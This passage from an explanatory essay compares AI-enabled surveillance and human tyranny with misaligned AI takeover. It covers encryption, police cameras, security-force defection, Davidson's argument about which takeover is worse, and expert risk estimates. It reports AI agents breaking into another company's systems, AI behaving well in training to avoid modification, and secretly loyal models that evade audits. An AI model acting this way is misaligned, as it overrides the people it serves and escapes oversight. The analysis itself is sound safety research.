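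If a supplier refuses to work with a government, the government can therefore run an open-weight model instead, which limits how much the refusal can hinder it. It would need computers and engineers, and the model may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but a somewhat weaker model would usually be good enough for sorting messages by topic. A refusal matters more for difficult work that only a few companies' models can do. Even for simpler work, it can still cause delay or bring a plan to public attention.

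### What encryption and other technical protections cover

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, so neither a court order to the company nor a tap on the network reveals its contents. A government that wants to read such messages has to get into individual phones. At NSO's 2016 price of $65,000 per phone, doing this to 10 million people would cost $650 billion. Encryption therefore offers strong protection against a government reading everyone's messages, but it protects a prominent dissident much less, because a government would readily pay $65,000 to read that person's messages.

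Encryption also leaves much exposed. The phone network can still locate a phone, and a messaging company may know who wrote to whom and when. Police can read messages on a phone they seize, and a member of a group chat can pass them on. An employer can install software that records messages on a work laptop before they are encrypted.

Governments can pressure the companies that provide encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest protection for cloud storage after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. Such orders are hard to enforce against software that anyone can copy, but most people use the software that comes with their phone.

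Data minimisation means collecting less information and deleting it sooner. No court order can make a company produce data it does not have. Google reduced the data it held when it moved users' location histories onto their own devices. But each company decides whether to do this, and according to the privacy website I Am Not the Product, Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap still keep location data on their servers.

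Differential privacy lets an organisation publish statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member. It does this by adding random errors. Formally, a method M has this property at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A small ε means one person's data hardly changes the result. Suppose a survey asks people whether they attended a banned protest. Each person secretly flips a coin, tells the truth if it lands heads, and otherwise flips again to choose "yes" or "no". Someone who attended says "yes" 75 percent of the time, and someone who did not says it 25 percent of the time, so e^ε is 75/25, or 3, and ε is about 1.1. If 10 percent of people attended, 30 percent will say "yes", and the researchers can work out the true share from that figure. But only a quarter of those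 who said "yes" were at the protest, so the police learn little from any one answer.

This protects people only from those who see the results, not from a government that already has the original records. None of these methods hides a face in the street or a public post. People can still protect themselves somewhat by revealing less. Lermen and colleagues' system matched far fewer of the Reddit users who had mentioned only one film than of those who had mentioned more.

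### What limits would cost the police

Police argue that such limits would leave crimes unsolved, and surveillance does help them solve crimes. In 2017, the criminologist Matthew Ashby published a study of about 250,000 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had camera footage in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent, and most types of crime were more likely to be solved when useful footage was available. The evidence that cameras prevent crime is weaker. A 2019 review of 40 years of research by Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 percent where cameras were installed, but there was no significant effect on violent crime.

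London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live face recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, raised ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. Some of those arrested would probably have been caught anyway. The cameras scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, so a rule that police may scan only people they suspect would end the programme.

Most of the limits described here would affect ordinary detective work much less. A detective who has footage of a robbery can ask a court for permission to search for the robber's face. Laws such as the AI Act let the detective begin before approval in an emergency. Asking adds hours of work to a case that may already have taken weeks.

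The conflict is sharpest when police have a crime but no suspect. Police identified Chatrie only because Google could search the records of every phone near the bank, which it can no longer do. Both a robber like him and a protester whose phone was on the same street now have a better chance of avoiding identification.

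## Concentrated human power and misaligned AI compared

A human takeover and an AI takeover, the worst forms of the two dangers, would both require much more capable AI than governments now use for repression. They differ in whether that AI would obey the ruler or escape human control.

### What each danger requires, and how soon

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published accounts of how people might lose control of AI. Abilities that would make a misaligned system more dangerous include deception, programming and long-term planning. People plotting a coup would want AI with the same abilities, but they would need less of it because a president or general already has legal authority, a budget and armed forces. Misaligned AI would have to acquire power or wait for people to hand it over.

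In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered if AI seized power. They could be dominated, with AI systems illegitimately controlling what they do; incapacitated, so that they could no longer build good lives; or disenfranchised, so that humanity lost its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to gain an extreme amount of power, and he regards the case for expecting this as speculative. A human tyrant could dominate and incapacitate a country's people using far weaker AI, as past tyrants did without any AI.

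Limited versions of both dangers already exist. Governments use software to find critics, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) predicts that the risk of losing control will grow as companies hand their AI research over to AI agents. A misaligned agent would then work inside the company and could pass its flaws to the models it helped to train. There is no well-tested forecast of when either kind of takeover might become possible.

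### How likely each one is

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a survey from late 2025, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how much harm each of 24 risks would cause by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

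| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The estimates are too close to rank the two risks, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18 percent figure runs from 12 to 25 percent. They also cover outcomes short of a takeover, because "power centralisation" included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a large financial loss was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

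There are also longer-term estimates of the risk from misaligned AI. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, so a minority gave much higher figures. Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Amodei's estimate could include more than misalignment.

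Researchers do not seem to have run a survey of similar size about a human takeover of a country or the world. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 55 percent of a panel of European experts were especially concerned about concentrated power, a larger share than for disinformation or discrimination. But the question was about threats to democracy, and it measured concern rather than probability. The larger number of estimates for misaligned AI reflects more research on it and does not show that it is more likely.

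The table compares the two takeovers themselves.

| | Human takeover | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI required | Obedient AI, more of it the fewer human helpers the ruler has | AI that can overpower people and escapes their control |
| Likelihood | No comparable survey estimate | Median of 5% among AI researchers for extinction or permanent loss of power |
| Harm | From lost freedoms to mass killing | From lost influence to extinction |
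| Duration | Decades in past dictatorships, possibly far longer with obedient AI | Permanent if people die out, otherwise unknown |
| Reversibility | People have often overthrown or outlived tyrants | Impossible after extinction |

### Whether rulers still need people to carry out orders

A ruler who has identified his opponents still has to act against them. Machines can now carry out some punishments with little human involvement, mainly by withdrawing something the state already controls, such as permission to travel. They do much less of the work that requires physical force.

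| Task | What machines can do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring a post | Find it and remove it | Decide ambiguous cases |
| Fining a driver | Detect the offence, identify the car and send the fine | Hear appeals and pursue people who do not pay |
| Stopping a journey | Turn a health code red or refuse to sell a ticket | Guard the gates |
| Making an arrest | Locate the person and alert the police | Detain the person |
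| Dispersing a crowd | Film it and identify participants | Confront the crowd |
| Running a prison | Watch cells and lock doors | Guard, feed and move prisoners |

Armed drones let a few operators kill from a distance, but people still maintain and arm the drones. A government that wants to clear a city square without a massacre also needs people on the ground, and those people sometimes hold back.

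#### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

A month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig despite rumours that the security forces had orders to shoot. *9 October in Leipzig*, a page on a website about the revolution, puts those forces at 8,000, or about one for every nine marchers. According to *October 9, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, the police chief suggested a retreat. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, could not be reached by phone, so Leipzig's acting party head decided on his own authority to revoke the order to intervene. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m.

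Two local officials made the decision, so the men at the railway station never had to choose whether to disobey, and this was not a mutiny. If the same officials had commanded machines instead of policemen, the evening in Leipzig might have ended the same way. To remove this kind of restraint, a ruler would have to automate command as well as force, or give every important order himself.

DW suggests that the size of the crowd overwhelmed the security forces, who had expected violence and did not know how to respond to a peaceful march. It contrasts Leipzig with the East German uprising of 1953 and with Tiananmen Square, where troops had crushed protests four months earlier. The Leipzig officials could have chosen differently, and Honecker might have if he had answered the phone.

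#### Refusals elsewhere

In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers and pilots disobeyed orders to attack crowds opposing President Ferdinand Marcos. One officer stalled by telling his superiors that his troops were still getting into position, according to Dawson College's *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (2017). Some marines aimed at protesters, burst into tears and retreated. One pilot refused to fire because civilian casualties were inevitable. Marcos fell within days. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored radio orders to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade to remove Slobodan Milošević.

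Much of this disobedience was quiet, and comparative research finds the same pattern. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns make them more likely to desert or switch sides. An earlier brief, *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016), reports that widespread defection substantially increases a nonviolent campaign's chance of success, and that brutal repression can end such a campaign quickly. Some of the defection may be a result of the campaign's success rather than a cause, since soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing.

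Rulers try to protect themselves from their own armies, for instance by creating rival forces that watch one another. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect during an uprising if the ruler had used many such measures, which may help explain why some apparently stable governments collapse quickly. But Dworschak (2020) found that one way of dividing the forces reduces the risk of defection.

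Surveillance could make quiet disobedience harder. A live drone feed would have exposed the Philippine officer's excuse, and trackers in police cars would have shown which Serbian units had not moved. But someone would still have had to punish those units. If many had disobeyed together, the ruler would have needed other forces willing to act against them.

Rulers still depend on people for arrests, prisons and crowd control, but this dependence does not reliably protect protesters. For example, Iranian security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026. Some human enforcers may refuse orders, and this is more likely if the movement is large and peaceful. Surveillance that stops crowds from forming removes this protection even if machines don't replace any soldiers.

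### Which takeover would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson (2025) considers what would happen if a person or an AI system took over the world. He concludes that an AI takeover might be less bad.

Davidson first compares an average person with an average AI system. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, and people still gain from bad behaviour that others do not notice. Developers can instead reward AI for being kind and honest, and can monitor its actions, and even its reasoning, much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson thinks current models are nicer than most people as a result, and expects this to remain true on average.

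But an average system would not necessarily be the one to take over. If AI seized power, this would suggest that its training had failed, so its values would probably be worse than average. Davidson is also much less certain about the values of future AI than about those of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person and each AI system has a score for how good its values are:

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those below −2 |
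|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −3.6 |

If the scores follow a bell curve and only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the AI that took over would be worse than the person who did, even though AI is better on average.

Davidson accepts that this effect exists but thinks it is overstated. In his view, whether AI seizes power depends more on whether it respects rules and accepts correction than on its goals. For example, developers might teach a system to care about human welfare but not teach it restraint, and it might then take over because it believed it could protect people better than they could protect themselves.

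By the same reasoning, Davidson argues, a person willing to take over the world is likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI system with strange goals would have no reason to make people suffer as an end in itself. He adds that AI capable of taking over would probably make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a ruler could avoid many of them by following AI advice.

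Some of Davidson's points favour a human ruler over a misaligned AI. Most people value happiness, love and friendship, and a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Future models may also spend most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, where the reward measures success rather than kindness. If such a system took over, it might use most of the world's resources for something of no value to people. Davidson still leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

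#### Replies to Davidson

In a forum discussion under the same title, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several commenters doubted that good behaviour in training reveals good values. They argued that a sufficiently capable system would behave well whatever its goals, because doing so would earn rewards and keep developers from changing it. In the note, Davidson anticipates part of this problem and suggests that people might build up oversight gradually, starting with systems they can still check. Nobody has shown that this would work for AI far more capable than people.

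Other critics point out that systems trained by trial and error often learn the wrong goal. In one example, engineers wanted software to recognise tumours, but it learned to recognise the rulers in the pictures. People could still understand that mistake, but the goals of a more complex system might be much stranger. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra became better at difficult tasks but less honest, which gives some support to Davidson's own worry about training for success.

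One commenter argued that the comparison depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, a system that escapes control may still have learned much of what its developers tried to teach it. If it is very hard, we would learn little new about the system's goals from a takeover, since they would have been nearly arbitrary from the start. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if alignment is fairly easy, which is also when an AI takeover is least likely.

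The most serious reason to think misaligned AI is worse than tyranny is that it could cause extinction. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants other people to love, fear or admire him. An AI system with arbitrary goals might have no use for people. One commenter argued, as MIRI does, that people could recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Another objected that no human has ever had enough power to do without everyone else, and that a ruler like Hitler might kill nearly everybody if he had AI companions and workers.

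Davidson does not estimate how likely either kind of ruler would be to cause extinction, and his conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities. If an AI takeover would usually kill everyone, the AI's lack of cruelty would matter little, except to people who think extreme and lasting suffering would be worse than extinction. His argument is more persuasive for AI that would keep people alive. It does not apply to a dictator who controls only one country, since the rest of the world would survive and could help end his rule.

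### Whether surveillance can make tyranny permanent

Concentrated power is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent tyranny also has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Dictatorships have ended not only through popular uprisings but also because the ruler died, the economy failed, foreign governments intervened or the elite split.

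A dictatorship can end after its ruler dies, as in Spain, which held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975. It can also survive a succession, as in North Korea, where leadership passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011. Surveillance cannot prevent a ruler's death, but it can help a chosen heir watch rivals.

North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Surveillance can stop hungry people from organising, even though it cannot produce food. Cheaper surveillance would have eased the strain of the Stasi's wages on East Germany's budget, but it would not have made the rest of the economy more productive.

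Watching citizens does little to stop a foreign army, such as the Tanzanian forces that drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. Foreign support can matter just as much. Soviet troops saved the East German government in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leadership left it to face the protests alone.

Surveillance may be most useful against a split in the elite, because the ruler has few people to watch and knows who they are. But the ruler depends on other people to run the system, and they can turn against him. On 17 October 1989, eight days after the march in Leipzig, Honecker's colleagues voted to remove him. Erich Mielke, whose ministry had watched the country for the party, voted with them.

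A simple calculation shows how much surveillance would have to achieve. If a dictatorship has the same chance d of falling each year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − d)^n

Suppose uprisings, succession, economic failure, foreign pressure and elite splits each add one percentage point to d, the chance that a dictatorship falls in a given year. Then d is 5 percent, and the dictatorship lasts 20 years on average. If surveillance prevented every uprising but changed nothing else, the average would rise to 25 years. If it also removed most of the other causes and cut d to 1 percent, the average would be 100 years, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, d would have to be about 0.07 percent.

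The case for lock-in is that obedient AI could reduce all five causes at once. It could staff the factories and the army, replace the ministers who might turn on the ruler, and carry out his wishes after his death. If he ruled the whole world, no foreign army could remove him. Surveillance would help with several of these tasks, but the argument depends mainly on replacing people with AI.

The ruler would also need AI that stayed loyal for centuries. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes AI whose goals match a person's at one moment from AI whose goals keep matching as the person's change. A dead ruler's system would need fixed goals, or his successors could change course. But if those goals contained a mistake, nobody could correct it. Each new generation of AI would have to inherit the same loyalty, and one failure could turn the tyranny into an AI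 takeover.

Cheap surveillance can help a dictatorship last longer, but permanent tyranny would also require solving much of the alignment problem. A misaligned AI in control would not have that difficulty. It would not grow old, and its copies might never split as human elites do. A limited loss of control can still be reversed, as it was when OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026.

### How each danger makes the other worse

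Unsafe AI is easier to hide in a company whose employees are afraid to speak. Suppose 50 people know that a model has failed an important safety test, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

If surveillance cut each person's chance of speaking out to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of the 50 would do so would fall to 22 percent. If the company instead replaced 45 of them with AI agents that reported only to its leaders, that chance would fall to 10 percent. An executive who was building a secretly loyal model would also be less likely to be exposed.

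Harm can also build up without a takeover plot. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that surveillance, disinformation and concentrated wealth could together do far more damage than each would separately. For example, a government could use surveillance to find material for blackmail, then use disinformation to discredit anyone who exposed it. Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power and that no AI seeks unlimited power. He argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study.

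Some defences reduce both dangers. An audit for hidden goals can expose a model that has accidentally learned to deceive its developers, or one that an executive has trained to serve him. Such audits are difficult in practice. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) built models with a limited secret loyalty and tested five auditing methods on them, none of which examine a model's internal workings. As the title indicates, such a loyalty can escape these methods. Auditors also need to be independent, because one who works for the chief executive has good reason to report accidental misbehaviour but may overlook a model's loyalty to him.

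#### When alignment helps the wrong people

Other defences reduce one risk but increase the other, as when alignment makes AI more useful to whoever controls it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this conflict in current alignment methods, including one that replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI model. The developers of that method acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

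Developers could try to lessen the conflict by aligning AI with everyone's interests rather than its owner's, so that it would refuse to help one group dominate the rest. But the owner could undo this, because a current model's refusals are easy to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore also recommend making models harder to manipulate, limiting what a misaligned AI could do, and above all improving governance.

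#### Merging ten companies into one

Suppose ten companies are racing to build very powerful AI, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing control of it. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one company does so is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent

To end the race, the government merges them into a single national project, which also has a 2 percent chance of losing control. But the project's leaders now have no rivals, so the chance that someone uses the AI to seize power rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. All these numbers are invented. Adding the two risks, and counting one of them double where it is twice as bad, gives these totals:

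| | Ten companies | One project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 18% | 2% |
| Human takeover | 1% | 10% |
| Total if both are equally bad | 19 | 12 |
| Total if AI takeover is twice as bad | 37 | 14 |
| Total if human takeover is twice as bad | 20 | 22 |

The merger is worthwhile in the first two comparisons but not in the third, so the decision depends partly on Davidson's question. The merger would be worthwhile in all three if good safeguards, such as independent auditors, courts and a rule that no single person can direct the AI, cut the chance of a human takeover from 10 percent to 4 percent.

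The case for merging also assumes that the companies would fail independently. If they all used the same training methods, they might all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either every company would lose control or none would, and the risk would be 2 percent with or without the merger. Merging them would then only make a human takeover more likely.
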